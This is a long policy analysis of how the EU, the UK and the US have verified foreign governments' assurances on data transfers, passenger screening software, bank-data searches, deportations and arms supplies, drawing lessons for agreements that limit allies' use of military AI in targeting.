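The Commission did not suspend either of the earlier arrangements, and both were still in force when the Court of Justice annulled them. It kept Safe Harbour for almost two years after its own critical review of November 2013. In July 2018 the European Parliament called for the suspension of Privacy Shield unless the United States complied fully by 1 September, and the Commission again left its decision in place. In *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), Skadden expects the Commission to keep the current decision in place too, because it has repeatedly found the United States adequate despite objections from regulators, activists and the court.

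The legal case for waiting is reasonable. Biden's order still limits surveillance, people can still take complaints to the Review Court, and the lapse of Section 702 did not give the agencies any new power. The test is whether American protection as a whole is essentially equivalent, so the loss of one safeguard need not be decisive. Suspension would not stop the surveillance, and many companies would go back to contracts.

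But the Commission has not published an analysis that makes this case. EDRi's *When the facts change, adequacy must be reviewed* describes how the campaign group and 36 other organisations and academics asked for one after the Slaughter ruling. In November, Duball could not establish how the Commission had responded to Talus. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Commission has examined the loss of the Board's quorum and of the FTC's independence and found the remaining safeguards sufficient, or has put off the question.

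The Commission has reasons to put off suspending the Framework. Suspension would immediately affect thousands of participating companies and the European businesses that send them data. The people it is meant to protect mostly cannot know whether an American agency has read their messages, so they put less pressure on the Commission. Waiting for the Court of Justice to annul the decision also lets the Commission avoid a direct confrontation with Washington.

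This is a commitment problem for the certifier. The Commission's power to withdraw its approval is meant to discourage the United States from weakening its safeguards, but withdrawal would also hurt Europe, and American officials can see that the Commission has not used that power against them since 2000. An ally that depended on another state's intelligence would face much the same problem if it threatened to stop sending telephone records. It might well decide that one broken condition was less harmful than losing the exchange.

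Part of the difficulty is that the Commission's decision has no expiry date, so it continues until the Commission or the Court of Justice ends it. Section 702 did have an expiry date, so deadlock in Congress ended the statute, and its supporters now have to win a vote to bring it back. An agreement on military AI could likewise make permission to receive new data end automatically if, for example, the ally's oversight body had lacked a quorum for six months. The sending government could extend the permission but would have to publish its reasons. The clause would also have to cover data already sent and operations already approved, because Section 702's transition clause has allowed collection to continue for months after the law expired.

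## Inspectors and limits on automated analysis in security data agreements

The EU has given a certificate an expiry date before. In September 2005 the Commission found that Canada's border agency adequately protected passenger name records, the details that airlines hold about each booking. The finding would expire after three and a half years unless the Commission extended it. The Commission did not, and an agreement that depended on the finding ended in September 2009, according to the CJEU's *Opinion 1/15 of the Court* (2017). Airlines kept sending the records because Canadian law required them to and Canada promised to honour its old commitments. But the expiry left the transfers without a sound legal basis in Europe, and the two sides negotiated a fuller treaty.

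The Canadian treaty and a 2010 agreement with the United States on bank transfers went further than the letters behind Privacy Shield. The treaty led the Court of Justice to set conditions for another state's screening software. Under the 2010 agreement, an overseer chosen by the Commission works inside the US Treasury and can block a search.

### Screening passengers before they land

The EU and Canada signed their new agreement on 25 June 2014. The European Parliament had to consent to it, but first it asked the Court of Justice whether the agreement complied with the Charter. The EU treaties allow this question before the EU concludes an international agreement, and a negative answer blocks the agreement until the parties change it. Adequacy decisions get no such advance check because they are the Commission's own acts, which is partly why Safe Harbour was in force for fifteen years before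 the Court examined it.

The CJEU gave its opinion on the agreement on 26 July 2017. Under the agreement, Canadian computers would analyse every passenger's record before the flight arrived, using "pre-established models and criteria". The court noted that the records could reveal passengers' dietary habits or health, and that Canada could keep them for up to five years. It still accepted that Canada could screen everyone on board, since every arriving passenger has to pass border checks. Its objections concerned how the screening worked and what happened to the records afterwards.

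The judges set conditions for the models and databases Canada used, because these mainly determined how far the screening intruded on people's lives. The models must be specific and reliable enough to pick out people who might come under reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious transnational crime, and they must not discriminate. The databases must be reliable, up to date and limited to those Canada uses against such crimes. The Commission and the French government conceded at the hearing that automated analysis of unverified booking data produces some errors. A person must therefore re-examine each match before Canada acts against a passenger. The draft already prohibited seriously adverse decisions based on automated processing alone, but it contained no adequate standard for the models.

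Unlike the Schrems judgments, Opinion 1/15 also addressed how well the software worked, which a certifier cannot learn from a statute. The judges set no numerical threshold for "reliable", but they expected the joint reviews of the agreement to use statistics and international research to check whether the models and databases were still reliable and current. Reviewers would need match counts and error rates for this, and only Canada could supply them.

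The judges also limited later use of the records. Once Canada had cleared a passenger to enter, officials could use the record during the stay only if new circumstances justified it, as PILA's *CJEU finds data transfer agreement between Canada and the EU incompatible* (2017) explains. Except in urgent cases, a court or independent body had to approve that use first. After the passenger left, Canada could keep the record only if objective evidence suggested a continuing risk. A state that sends telephone records to an ally could adopt the same rule. Permission to search the records for one investigation would then not allow the ally to run them through other software a year later.

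The draft's oversight provisions were also weak. They let Canada choose between an independent public authority and a body "created by administrative means" with a record of acting autonomously. The judges objected that the second kind of body, despite its record, might take instructions from a superior, and the Charter requires a fully independent authority to supervise data protection.

Canada could have refused to renegotiate, but it agreed on a new text with the EU, and the European Parliament approved it on 12 March 2025 by 521 votes to 90 (European Parliament, *EU/Canada Agreement*, 2025). The table of contents, reproduced in Lexaris' *Agreement between Canada and the European Union*, lists separate articles on oversight, automated processing and the logging of how officials use the data. Wahl reported in *Council Concluded EU-Canada PNR Agreement* (2025) that the EU had completed its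 side of the ratification on 14 April 2025 but Canada had yet to ratify. A year later, the online entry for *Agreement between Canada and the European Union* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) still listed the date of entry into force as unknown or the agreement as not yet in force.

Advance review kept a defective agreement from taking effect, but it also left the transfers without any EU agreement for many more years. A certifier that wants to block a bad arrangement needs to decide what will happen to the data in the meantime, because the other state has less reason to negotiate quickly if the transfers continue.

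### Software that changes its own criteria

Police units in EU member states screen air travellers under the EU's own law on passenger records, the PNR Directive of 2016. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's version of the scheme. On 21 June 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. Among other things, it held that a member state may not apply the scheme to flights within the EU unless it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable (CJEU, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19*, 2022).

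The directive allows police to assess passengers against "pre-determined criteria". The commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* explains that the judges held that "pre-determined" excludes self-learning systems that can change the assessment process "without human intervention or review". One of their concerns was that if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, the officer who reviews the match has little basis for checking it, and the passenger cannot contest it effectively in court.

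The judges had evidence that the officer's review mattered. In 2018 and 2019, officers found that at least five out of six people identified by the automated processing were false matches. Quite accurate software can produce such a high share of false matches when it searches for something rare. Suppose that 100 of a million passengers are involved in serious crime, and that the software flags 90 of them along with 0.05% of everyone else. It will flag about 500 innocent people, and roughly 85% of its matches will be wrong.

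The ruling plainly prohibits a system that keeps adjusting its own criteria while in use. It is less clear whether it prohibits a machine learning model that a developer trains on old records and freezes, and that an official then approves. Such a model does not change without human review, so it arguably satisfies the ruling's wording. But it may still be too complex for anyone to explain a particular match, in which case the judges' reasons for the ban apply to it almost as strongly. The safer reading is that a frozen model is acceptable only if the reviewing officer can find out why it flagged someone.

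A promise about military AI would raise the same two issues, and they call for different evidence. An inspector can compare versions to establish that software has not changed since its approval. An officer's ability to understand the software's output depends on the officer as well as the software, and it may change under time pressure.

The judges also required member states to give reviewing officers clear and objective criteria, so that they treat similar matches alike, and to keep records that let others check the officers' decisions. A court hearing a challenge must be able to examine the assessment criteria and how the program applies them, and so must the person concerned, except where state security is at stake.

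These rules bind the EU's own member states, so the charge of a double standard is weak for passenger data. However, the directive does not cover records that an intelligence service obtains by other means.

### An overseer in the US Treasury

The bank data agreement placed a foreign inspector next to the people using the software, which neither passenger data ruling did. The EU had unusual bargaining power to secure this because a company had changed where it stored its records. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, to hand over messages stored in the United States. Until the end of 2009, SWIFT kept identical copies of all relevant messages on servers in Europe and the United States. From January 2010 it stored some of them only in Europe, so the Treasury needed European cooperation to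 obtain those. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement that February but accepted a revised version in July, which took effect on 1 August 2010.

The agreement allows the data to be used only to investigate terrorism and its financing. It also prohibits data mining and other algorithmic or automated profiling, which makes it an unusually close precedent for an agreed limit on AI. Analysts may search for a person or organisation only if existing information suggests a link to terrorism, and they must enter that link before the system will run the search.

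Europol, the EU's police agency, makes the first check before any data leaves Europe. Roughly once a month, the Treasury sends Europol a request naming the types of message and the regions it wants, with a supporting file. After a legal review and advice from its data protection officer, Europol decides whether the request is as narrow as possible and otherwise meets the agreement's terms. If Europol approves, SWIFT must supply the data, which Europol does not see.

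The second check takes place in Washington, where SWIFT has appointed three full-time overseers. The Commission appoints a fourth, who needs US approval and a US security clearance. The overseers can watch searches in real time or review them later, demand further justification, and block any search that appears to break the rules. Even when they review a search later, the Treasury passes nothing on until they have finished.

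The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) gives figures for December 2018 to November 2021. Treasury analysts ran 29,807 searches, and the overseers checked every one within a working day. The overseers questioned 697 and blocked 114 because the search terms were too broad. The checks also applied to European requests. Member states and Europol asked the Treasury for 508 searches, and 44 of these requests needed more evidence of a link to terrorism before the Treasury could process them.

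The overseers thus blocked about one search in 260. A rate this low could mean that analysts are careful because they know someone is watching, or that the overseers are lenient. The figure is still far more informative than the standard letters of the US Data Protection Review Court, because it shows that people outside the Treasury can and sometimes do stop American searches.

Joint reviews provide a check on the overseers. For the sixth review, two Commission officials and two experts from European data protection authorities visited Washington in March 2022. They had access to the search logs, chose 20 searches at random and found no breach, although the Treasury withheld some details because investigations were ongoing. If one search in a hundred had broken the rules, though, a random sample of 20 would have missed all of them about 82% of the time. The Commission's officials also decided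 not to revisit the overseers' office or watch a demonstration search, since most of the team had taken part in the previous review.

The reviewers had to sign non-disclosure agreements and could read some documents only at the Treasury. American officials checked the report for secrets before publication. The reviewers said that these conditions did not hamper them and that the report included every issue they had found. The report criticized the five-year deletion rule for not covering messages that analysts had opened, most of which they close after a few seconds. The European Commission received no assurance that the Treasury ever deleted these messages. The Treasury was working on software to fix this.

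In September 2020, the Treasury found that it still held raw data more than five years old, which breached the agreement. Staff had saved the data by mistake while moving files to new storage, even though SWIFT's auditors were watching the copying. The Treasury told the auditors, who witnessed the deletion a week later. Analysts had not been able to search the old data, so the harm was probably slight. But the independent auditors had missed the mistake, and the correction depended on the Treasury reporting its own error.

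Individuals played almost no part in enforcing the agreement. Nobody had ever brought a claim for redress in the United States, and the Treasury had received no requests from Europeans during the period to check whether it had respected their rights. The agreement does not depend on a complainant like Schrems, so it is better suited to a secret activity, but it relies heavily on a handful of overseers and on regular reviews. The two sides agreed to hold the next review in early 2024, but no report on it appears to be public.

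### Requests that Europol could not judge

Europol's check was weak at first. In November 2010 its Joint Supervisory Body, made up of members of national data protection authorities, inspected how the agency handled American requests. Europol had approved every request, but the supervisory body reported in March 2011 that the written requests were almost identical and too general for Europol to judge whether they met the agreement's terms. Treasury officials had given Europol's staff further information orally, on condition that nobody took notes, so the supervisory body could not examine that information.

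The formal procedure was in place from the start, but Europol lacked the information to use it properly. An inspector in that position can be worse than none, because its approval leads others to believe that it has properly checked the request.

The Treasury's monthly requests have improved a good deal, and the European Commission attributed much of the improvement to Europol's demands for more detail. By the sixth review, the requests averaged 136 pages. Repetition remained a concern, and after an inspection in February 2019 the EU's data protection supervisor wanted each request to show more clearly what had changed since the previous month. Europol approved all 33 requests it received in the review period, usually within two days, without asking for further information.

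Europol also has an interest in approving the Treasury's requests for data. It receives almost half of the leads from all searches and passes them to national police forces, and it sent the Treasury 52 search requests of its own. The Commission warned that this cooperation must remain separate from verification. Europol's knowledge of terrorism helps it understand a request, but an agency that wants the results is badly placed to insist on a smaller request. Giving verification to a different agency would be a better safeguard.

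Secrecy also limited oversight of Europol. In 2014 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, asked to read a later report by the supervisory body. Europol refused because the United States had not consented. An agreement on inspection should settle beforehand who may read the findings, since the inspected state will otherwise tend to decide.

### Access by another route

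In September 2013 Brazilian television and the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, citing documents from Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had gained access to SWIFT's network. If this was true, the United States was taking bank data without Europol's approval and where the overseers could not see it. The Commission opened formal consultations under the agreement. In October the European Parliament voted 280 to 254 to call for the agreement's suspension, but the vote was not binding.

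The Commission ended the consultations on 27 November 2013, the same day it published its criticism of Safe Harbour. It had found no evidence that the United States had broken the agreement. It relied mainly on written assurances from the Treasury, and SWIFT had told the Commission that it knew of no unauthorised access. Although the agreement was built on inspection, it gave nobody the right to inspect the NSA, where the allegation was most serious, so no European official did.

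The Treasury confirmed the assurances during the sixth review. It stated that since August 2010 no American department or agency had collected payment messages "from the Designated Provider in the European Union", meaning SWIFT, or used subpoenas to obtain data stored there, except as the agreement allowed. The denial is valuable because it covers the whole government, including the NSA, but it concerns only data from SWIFT in the EU. According to *Der Spiegel*, one of the NSA's methods was to read SWIFT printer traffic from numerous banks. An agency could take messages from a bank, or from a contractor outside Europe, without making the Treasury's statement false.

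In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published files that appeared to show that the NSA had broken into the systems of EastNets, a Dubai company that connects banks to SWIFT. EastNets denied that its systems had been compromised. Even if the files were genuine, the operation might not have breached the agreement, which governs data that SWIFT stores in the EU. But it would have given the United States payment data that was not subject to the limits it had accepted in Washington.

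The Commission also had practical reasons not to press the matter, since European police use the American searches heavily and would have lost access to them under a suspension. In February 2026 the Commission still described the agreement as a source of valuable leads. It also announced a study for a European system to trace terrorist finance, and it wants that system in place by 2030. The system would cover payments within Europe for which the Treasury does not receive data, so it may supplement the American searches more than replace them.

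An overseer can therefore be effective within one channel and know nothing about the others. Suppose the ally with the telephone records lets a foreign overseer sit beside its analysts and block any query from software that nominates targets. The overseer would not notice if a second agency intercepted the same calls and ran them through the same software. The overseer also could not follow a name after an analyst had passed it on. Similarly, the Treasury told the reviewers that it "does not and could not track" where authorities use its leads to gather evidence for court.

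The agreement's wording can close some of this gap. The sending state can ask for a declaration that covers every agency and every source of the same kind of information, and can require the ally to mark each lead so that later users know which conditions apply. A false declaration would then be a clear breach if it were discovered. Until then, the sending state would have inspected only one office and would be relying on the ally's word for the rest.

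## Assurances about deported people and supplied weapons

Courts have examined foreign governments' promises most closely when a state wants to deport someone. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids deportation if the person would face a real risk of torture, however dangerous that person is. A government seeking to deport a terrorism suspect may therefore ask the receiving country to promise that its police will treat the suspect properly. Judges have to decide before the flight leaves whether to believe the promise, because a later ruling may come too late to help.

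### Jordan's promise about one man

Omar Othman, a Jordanian Islamist cleric better known as Abu Qatada, fled Jordan for Pakistan and then came to Britain in 1993. He claimed asylum, saying the Jordanian authorities had tortured him, and Britain recognised him as a refugee the next year. Jordanian courts later convicted him twice in his absence of conspiring to cause explosions. The British government came to regard him as a threat to national security, but in 2001 the Foreign Office advised that the Convention ruled out deporting terrorism suspects to Jordan.

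Britain then signed a memorandum of understanding with Jordan on 10 August 2005 and gave Othman notice of deportation the next day. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Othman (Abu Qatada) v. the United Kingdom* (2012), Jordan promised humane treatment, a prompt appearance before a judge and a fair trial. If Jordan detained him within three years of his return, independent monitors could visit at least once a fortnight, interview him in private and report to Britain. Either government could withdraw on six months' notice, but the promises would still protect anyone already returned. That clause addressed the risk that Jordan might later change its mind, although the memorandum may not have been binding in Jordanian law.

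The monitor was the Adaleh Centre, a Jordanian human rights organisation founded in 2003 that had never monitored detainees. Jordan's better-known National Centre for Human Rights had declined the job. Britain gave Adaleh grants worth £774,898, partly to set up a team of experts. A Human Rights Watch researcher said that Adaleh's head seemed to be hearing the details of the British proceedings for the first time when they discussed the case.

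Othman appealed to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a British tribunal that can hear secret evidence. SIAC accepts an assurance only if its terms would prevent ill-treatment, the foreign government gave it in good faith, there is an objective reason to expect that government to comply, and someone can verify that it does. The tribunal accepted Jordan's assurances in February 2007, after hearing from a British diplomat about the negotiations and from three academics whom Othman called. Two months later, in another case, it rejected Libya's assurances because it considered Muammar Gaddafi's government too changeable.

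In Othman's case, SIAC also considered Sweden's earlier expulsion of a man named Agiza to Egypt, which tortured him despite having given assurances. Swedish officials had felt that asking to see him early on would show a lack of confidence in the Egyptians. SIAC did not find this attitude in Britain, Jordan or the Adaleh Centre, and it thought Britain's relationship with Jordan was stronger than Sweden's with Egypt. Allies can avoid Sweden's problem by agreeing on routine inspections beforehand, because a scheduled visit doesn't imply distrust.

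### The eleven factors

Britain's highest court upheld the deportation in 2009, and Othman took his case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The Strasbourg judges held that an assurance is never sufficient in itself. They have to examine whether it would protect the person in practice, and only in rare cases is a country's record so bad that its promises count for nothing. Otherwise they consider, among other things:

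1. whether the court has seen the terms of the assurance
2. whether the terms are specific or vague
3. who gave the assurance, and whether that person can bind the state
4. whether local authorities will obey a promise that the central government made
5. whether the treatment in question is legal or illegal in the receiving state
6. whether the receiving state is a party to the European Convention
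7. how long and strong relations between the two states have been, and whether the receiving state has kept similar promises
8. whether diplomats or other monitors can objectively verify compliance, with unrestricted access to the person's lawyers
9. whether the receiving state has an effective system against torture, which includes cooperating with international monitors and punishing offenders
10. whether the receiving state has ill-treated this person before
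11. whether courts in the sending state have examined the assurance's reliability

The legality of the treatment matters because it affects what the state must do to keep its promise. A government that promises not to execute a prisoner gives up something its law allows, and it usually needs only to instruct its prosecutors and courts. The judges are more sceptical of a promise not to torture a prisoner, because the government is promising to obey a law that its own officers already break.

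The judges found it proved beyond reasonable doubt that Jordan's General Intelligence Directorate, which would hold Othman, systematically tortured detainees, particularly Islamists, and that nobody punished it. Both sides accepted that he would be at real risk without the memorandum.

The judges nevertheless accepted the promise against ill-treatment. The memorandum was more detailed and formal than any assurance they had previously examined. The King of Jordan and senior officers of the Directorate supported it, and some of those officers had helped negotiate it. Jordan valued its long friendship with Britain. The judges also thought that Othman's fame would protect him, because his ill-treatment would cause international outrage. They acknowledged Adaleh's inexperience but agreed with SIAC that the visits themselves were what mattered.

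Othman argued that a country that broke its treaty obligations not to torture could not be trusted to keep a non-binding promise. The judges treated such breaches as only one factor. Otherwise, as a British judge had pointed out earlier in the case, a deporting state could never rely on an assurance when it needed one. That is a fair answer, but it means the assurance has to add something to the law the receiving state is already breaking. In this case, the assurance added named officials who had agreed to it, regular visits, and a foreign government with a reason to ask questions.

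Three human rights organisations objected that neither government would want to reveal a breach, because Britain would be admitting that it had sent a man to be tortured and could no longer use the same arrangement for others. If monitors visit only one prisoner, he also cannot complain anonymously, which is why the International Committee of the Red Cross never visits single detainees. The judges replied that Britain had a broad interest in seeing the assurances respected and that British funding made Adaleh more independent, "at least from the Jordanian Government". The qualification matters because Britain also wanted the deportation policy to succeed. Adaleh's visits would probably have deterred crude abuse, but they were less certain to expose a hidden breach.

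### Confessions at the retrial

The court still barred the deportation because Jordan planned to try Othman again on the same charges. The case against him relied mainly on confessions by two co-defendants, who said that intelligence officers had beaten them on the soles of their feet. Five months later, a doctor examined the defendants in one of the trials and found scars and bruises. According to one defendant's appeal, an intelligence officer testified that he had destroyed the interrogation tapes on a superior's orders.

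The memorandum promised a fair trial in general terms, and Jordanian law already prohibited evidence obtained by torture. But once a suspect had repeated a confession to the public prosecutor, the defence had to show that it had been forced. The prosecutor was a military officer who worked in the intelligence service's building. The State Security Court, where military judges would hear the retrial, had already rejected the torture allegations once and routinely rejected similar ones. The Strasbourg judges therefore doubted that the legal prohibition had "any real practical value".

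Britain argued that Othman had to show that torture was at least more likely than not, and he conceded that he could not. The judges held that a real risk was enough. Interrogators torture in secret and know how to avoid leaving marks, and the judges thought it unfair to demand stronger proof from a defendant when the courts themselves were complicit. They found a real risk that the retrial would be a "flagrant denial of justice". The court had first said 22 years earlier that an unfair trial abroad could prevent a removal, but this was the first time it found that one would.

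The promise to keep Othman safe in custody depended on a few senior officers controlling their subordinates while monitors watched. The promise of a fair trial required a military court to start investigating allegations that it usually dismissed, and neither the King's support nor Adaleh's visits gave much reason to expect that.

Britain and Jordan addressed the problem in a 2013 treaty. Where there were serious and credible allegations of torture, the treaty required Jordanian prosecutors to prove that a statement was voluntary before using it. This replaced a general promise of fairness with a rule that an observer at the trial could check. Britain deported Othman that July, and Jordanian courts acquitted him in both cases in 2014.

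### Rwanda's promise and its asylum system

In April 2022 Britain signed a memorandum to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, which would decide their claims. Rwanda promised to follow the Refugee Convention and not to return refugees to danger (refoulement). The memorandum was not binding in international law, but it provided for a monitoring committee. Britain paid £140 million that month and made further contributions to a Rwandan development fund conditional on compliance.

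The High Court in London accepted the promise, saying the government had the expertise to judge "promises made by a friendly foreign state". The court would overrule the government's opinion only on compelling evidence. In *R (AAA (Syria) and others) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2023), the UK Supreme Court rejected that approach. It held that judges should give weight to the government's view of an assurance, but must consider it with all the other evidence and decide for themselves whether there is a real risk.

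The government's own preparation showed the danger of deferring to its judgment. Foreign Office officials had initially advised against giving Rwanda priority as a partner. Home Office staff then assessed Rwanda's asylum system through desk research and two short visits, and relied heavily on what the Rwandan government told them. An independent reviewer later found "fundamental gaps of information" in their work.

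The best evidence came from the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, which had worked in Rwanda since 1993 and had 332 staff there. It reported that Rwanda's asylum committee had rejected every claim from Afghans, Syrians and Yemenis from 2020 to 2022. Britain had granted 74% of Afghan claims, 98% of Syrian claims and 40% of Yemeni claims over the same period. The Rwandan rejections may involve few people, since the country decided only 152 individual claims between 2019 and June 2022. But so small a caseload was also a problem, because Rwanda was about to receive asylum seekers from countries its officials hardly knew. Applicants could in theory appeal to Rwanda's High Court, but none had ever done so.

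During the negotiations, in March 2022, Rwanda expelled two Afghans who had claimed asylum at Kigali airport, and they ended up back in Afghanistan. Six days after signing the memorandum, it sent a Syrian back to Syria via Turkey. Rwandan officials denied that such expulsions were refoulement, because they believed they could expel people who had used forged documents or had not claimed asylum immediately on arrival. Monitors cannot easily correct a breach that the other government sincerely regards as lawful. Allies that exchange promises about AI should likewise check that they interpret the terms the same way.

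Rwanda had given Israel a similar promise in 2013. Israel sent Eritreans and Sudanese to Rwanda under that agreement, and UNHCR documented more than 100 who were then taken to the Ugandan border or put on flights to Uganda. The British government called the agreement irrelevant and apparently never investigated why it had failed. The Supreme Court disagreed. It had held in a 2021 extradition case that a broken promise counts as evidence whichever state received it. An ally that has ignored one country's conditions on shared intelligence has similarly given other countries a reason for caution.

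The UK government's lawyers argued that nobody doubted Rwanda's good faith, that Rwanda had money and reputation at stake, and that monitors would discover any failures. The UK Supreme Court accepted the first two points and agreed that monitoring was a further safeguard. But on 15 November 2023 it ruled unanimously against the policy of sending asylum seekers to Rwanda, because Rwanda had not yet made the necessary changes, even if it might make them later. Monitors might help to improve the system over time, but too late for someone whom Rwanda had wrongly sent back in the first few months.

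UNHCR had an interest in the outcome, since it believes that countries should normally decide the claims of asylum seekers who reach their territory. The judges took this into account but found UNHCR's evidence moderate in tone and largely uncontradicted. The British government could have responded with better information about how Rwanda treated applicants, but had not collected any.

The ruling is consistent with *Othman*, because Jordan mostly had to stop its officers from harming one famous prisoner, whereas Rwanda had to make fair decisions about many people with hardly anyone watching. An army that sincerely promises careful human review of every target its software proposes may be in Rwanda's position if it has too few trained officers to do the reviews.

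The government responded by turning the memorandum into a binding treaty and securing the Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Act 2024, as the refugee lawyer Guy Goodwin-Gill describes in *Introductory Note to R (AAA (Syria) and Others) v. Secretary of State*. The treaty dealt with the court's main objection on paper, because Rwanda agreed not to send the people it received anywhere except back to Britain. Rwanda also agreed to set up a new appeal body with foreign judges.

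The Act required officials and courts to treat Rwanda as safe. People could still argue that they would be in danger there because of their individual circumstances, but not that Rwanda might send them on to another country. Parliament had stopped British judges from considering the evidence that had persuaded them five months earlier. If the treaty had solved the problem, the government could have shown this to a court. Instead, the law would declare Rwanda safe whatever happened there, so the declaration no longer gave anyone a reason to believe the promise.

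Rwanda's assurances were never tested in practice, because a new British government abandoned the scheme in July 2024, before anyone had been forcibly removed under it. Parliament later repealed the Act.

### Assurances from countries that receive American weapons

In February 2024, President Biden took a similar approach to weapons in National Security Memorandum 20, which required the Secretary of State to obtain "credible and reliable written assurances" from governments that received American arms (Gluck 2024). They had to promise to use the weapons in accordance with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and not to arbitrarily obstruct American humanitarian aid. Countries already fighting had 45 days to give their assurances, and the administration had to report to Congress within 90 days on whether they were keeping them.

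Seven governments in active conflicts gave assurances, namely Colombia, Iraq, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Somalia and Ukraine. On 10 May 2024 the State Department's *Report to Congress under Section 2 of the National Security Memorandum* (2024) found all seven governments' assurances credible and reliable enough for weapons deliveries to continue, despite "serious concerns" about events in some of the countries.

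Most attention went to Israel, which was fighting Hamas in Gaza after the attacks of 7 October 2023. Just Security's *Key Takeaways from Biden Administration Report on Israeli Use of US Weapons* quotes the central finding that it was "reasonable to assess" that Israeli forces had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with humanitarian law or best practices for protecting civilians. The word "or" let the department express concern without stating that Israel had broken the law, since an army can fall short of best practices and still act legally.

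According to JURIST's *US State Department report says Israel may have acted 'inconsistently' with international law obligations* (2024), the State Department could not determine whether Israel had used American weapons in particular incidents, and said that Israel had not supplied complete information. The department knew Israel's rules and procedures for protecting civilians but did not fully know how Israeli forces applied them. The Commission has the same difficulty with American surveillance, although the State Department was dealing with a close military partner that depended on American deliveries.

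Critics thought the findings contradicted the conclusion. The head of Oxfam America called the report "a slap in the face" to the organisations that had provided first-hand evidence, according to Common Dreams (2024). Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, praised its "tough, honest look" at Israel's conduct but was disappointed by the outcome. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, reported that some senior officials at the department had advised Secretary of State Antony Blinken not to accept Israel's assurances as credible.

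The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, defended Israel's record in *Blinken's Report to Congress Highlights Israel's Robust Law of War Compliance Framework* (2024). It stressed that the department had not concluded that Israel was violating the law with American weapons, and it pointed to the detailed account in Blinken's report of how Israel investigates civilian casualties. Such investigations matter because a state that looks into possible breaches and punishes offenders is easier to trust. But the *Othman* judges asked whether Jordan punished torturers in practice, and a description of Israel's procedures does not show whether Israel punishes those responsible for unlawful strikes.

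The department also defended the memorandum as a way to influence other governments, and credited the process with encouraging Israel to let more aid into Gaza. That is plausible, but Israel was under other American pressure at the time, so it is hard to say how much the assurances contributed. A government reviewing another's assurances can get concessions while its decision is pending, but it loses much of this influence if the other government is sure of approval.

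### How a court and an ally treat missing evidence

The State Department had good reason to be cautious about individual strikes. To decide whether an attack was lawful, an investigator usually needs to know what the commander expected to hit and how many civilians he thought were nearby. A news photograph of a destroyed building does not show this, even if it shows a fragment of an American bomb.

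But the memorandum also called for a judgment of whether Israel's assurance was credible, and a certifier can make that judgment from a pattern of conduct without proving any single violation. The UK Supreme Court considered whether Rwanda's record and asylum system left a real risk that asylum seekers would be returned, without establishing that Rwanda would return any particular one. The State Department accepted Israel's assurance despite what it called "sufficient reported incidents to raise serious concerns", as quoted in J Street's *Report Assessing Credibility of Israeli Assurances Pursuant to NSM 20* (2024).

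In *Othman*, the judges lowered the standard of proof because the Jordanian authorities controlled the evidence and had failed to investigate the allegations properly. In the American report, by contrast, gaps in Israel's disclosures made it harder to reach a finding against Israel. That approach gives a government that wants to keep receiving weapons a reason to answer fewer questions.

The standards differ partly because the laws differ. The ban on sending people to face torture is absolute, so British and European judges cannot weigh the risk against the benefits of deportation. American officials were supplying an ally at war and had strategic reasons not to stop, much as the Commission was reluctant to give up transatlantic data flows. The administration could withhold weapons, and had held back a shipment of large bombs earlier that month because of Israel's plans to attack the city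 of Rafah. But it made that decision separately from the assurances, which it later accepted.

Judges in deportation cases have the further advantage of hearing from the person facing deportation, who is still in the country, has a lawyer and can call witnesses. The government therefore has to defend the assurance against someone with a strong reason to challenge it. People in Gaza could not cross-examine State Department officials about the assurances on supplied weapons. Congress received the report and its members could criticise it, but the memorandum gave no outside body the power to reject an assurance that the Secretary of State had accepted.

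The Trump administration rescinded the memorandum in February 2025, a year after Biden issued it. Older statutes still restrict military aid to governments that abuse human rights or obstruct American relief, but the State Department no longer has to collect these written assurances or tell Congress whether recipients are keeping them. The memorandum grew out of an amendment that Senator Chris Van Hollen had proposed. If Congress had passed the amendment, the president would have needed another vote of Congress to repeal it.

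## What governments have promised about their own military AI

The executive branch writes most American limits on military AI and can withdraw them, as it can the memorandum on weapons assurances. Many other governments have relied on non-binding joint declarations. An ally deciding whether to send its telephone records would have to find out which of these texts still apply and whether any covers software that proposes targets.

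### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive permits such weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A person does not have to approve every attack. In some circumstances, an officer might exercise enough judgment by choosing the area, duration and kind of target before launching the weapon.

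Allies word the idea differently. British policy requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles require "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Two governments could sign a joint text using any of these phrases and still expect quite different things from an officer in an operations room.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Software that searches telephone records and suggests names to an officer does not meet this definition, so the Pentagon could follow its rules on autonomous weapons and still break the sending state's condition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a wider definition that would treat the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. In *The Pentagon's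 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers to update the existing definitions.

On paper, the directive sets a demanding procedure for the weapons it does cover. Three senior officials must approve a system before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it, with the acquisition chief replacing the research chief (Congressional Research Service, 2026). If machine learning or anything else changes how the system operates, the Pentagon must test it again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. People must also be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to the entry *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

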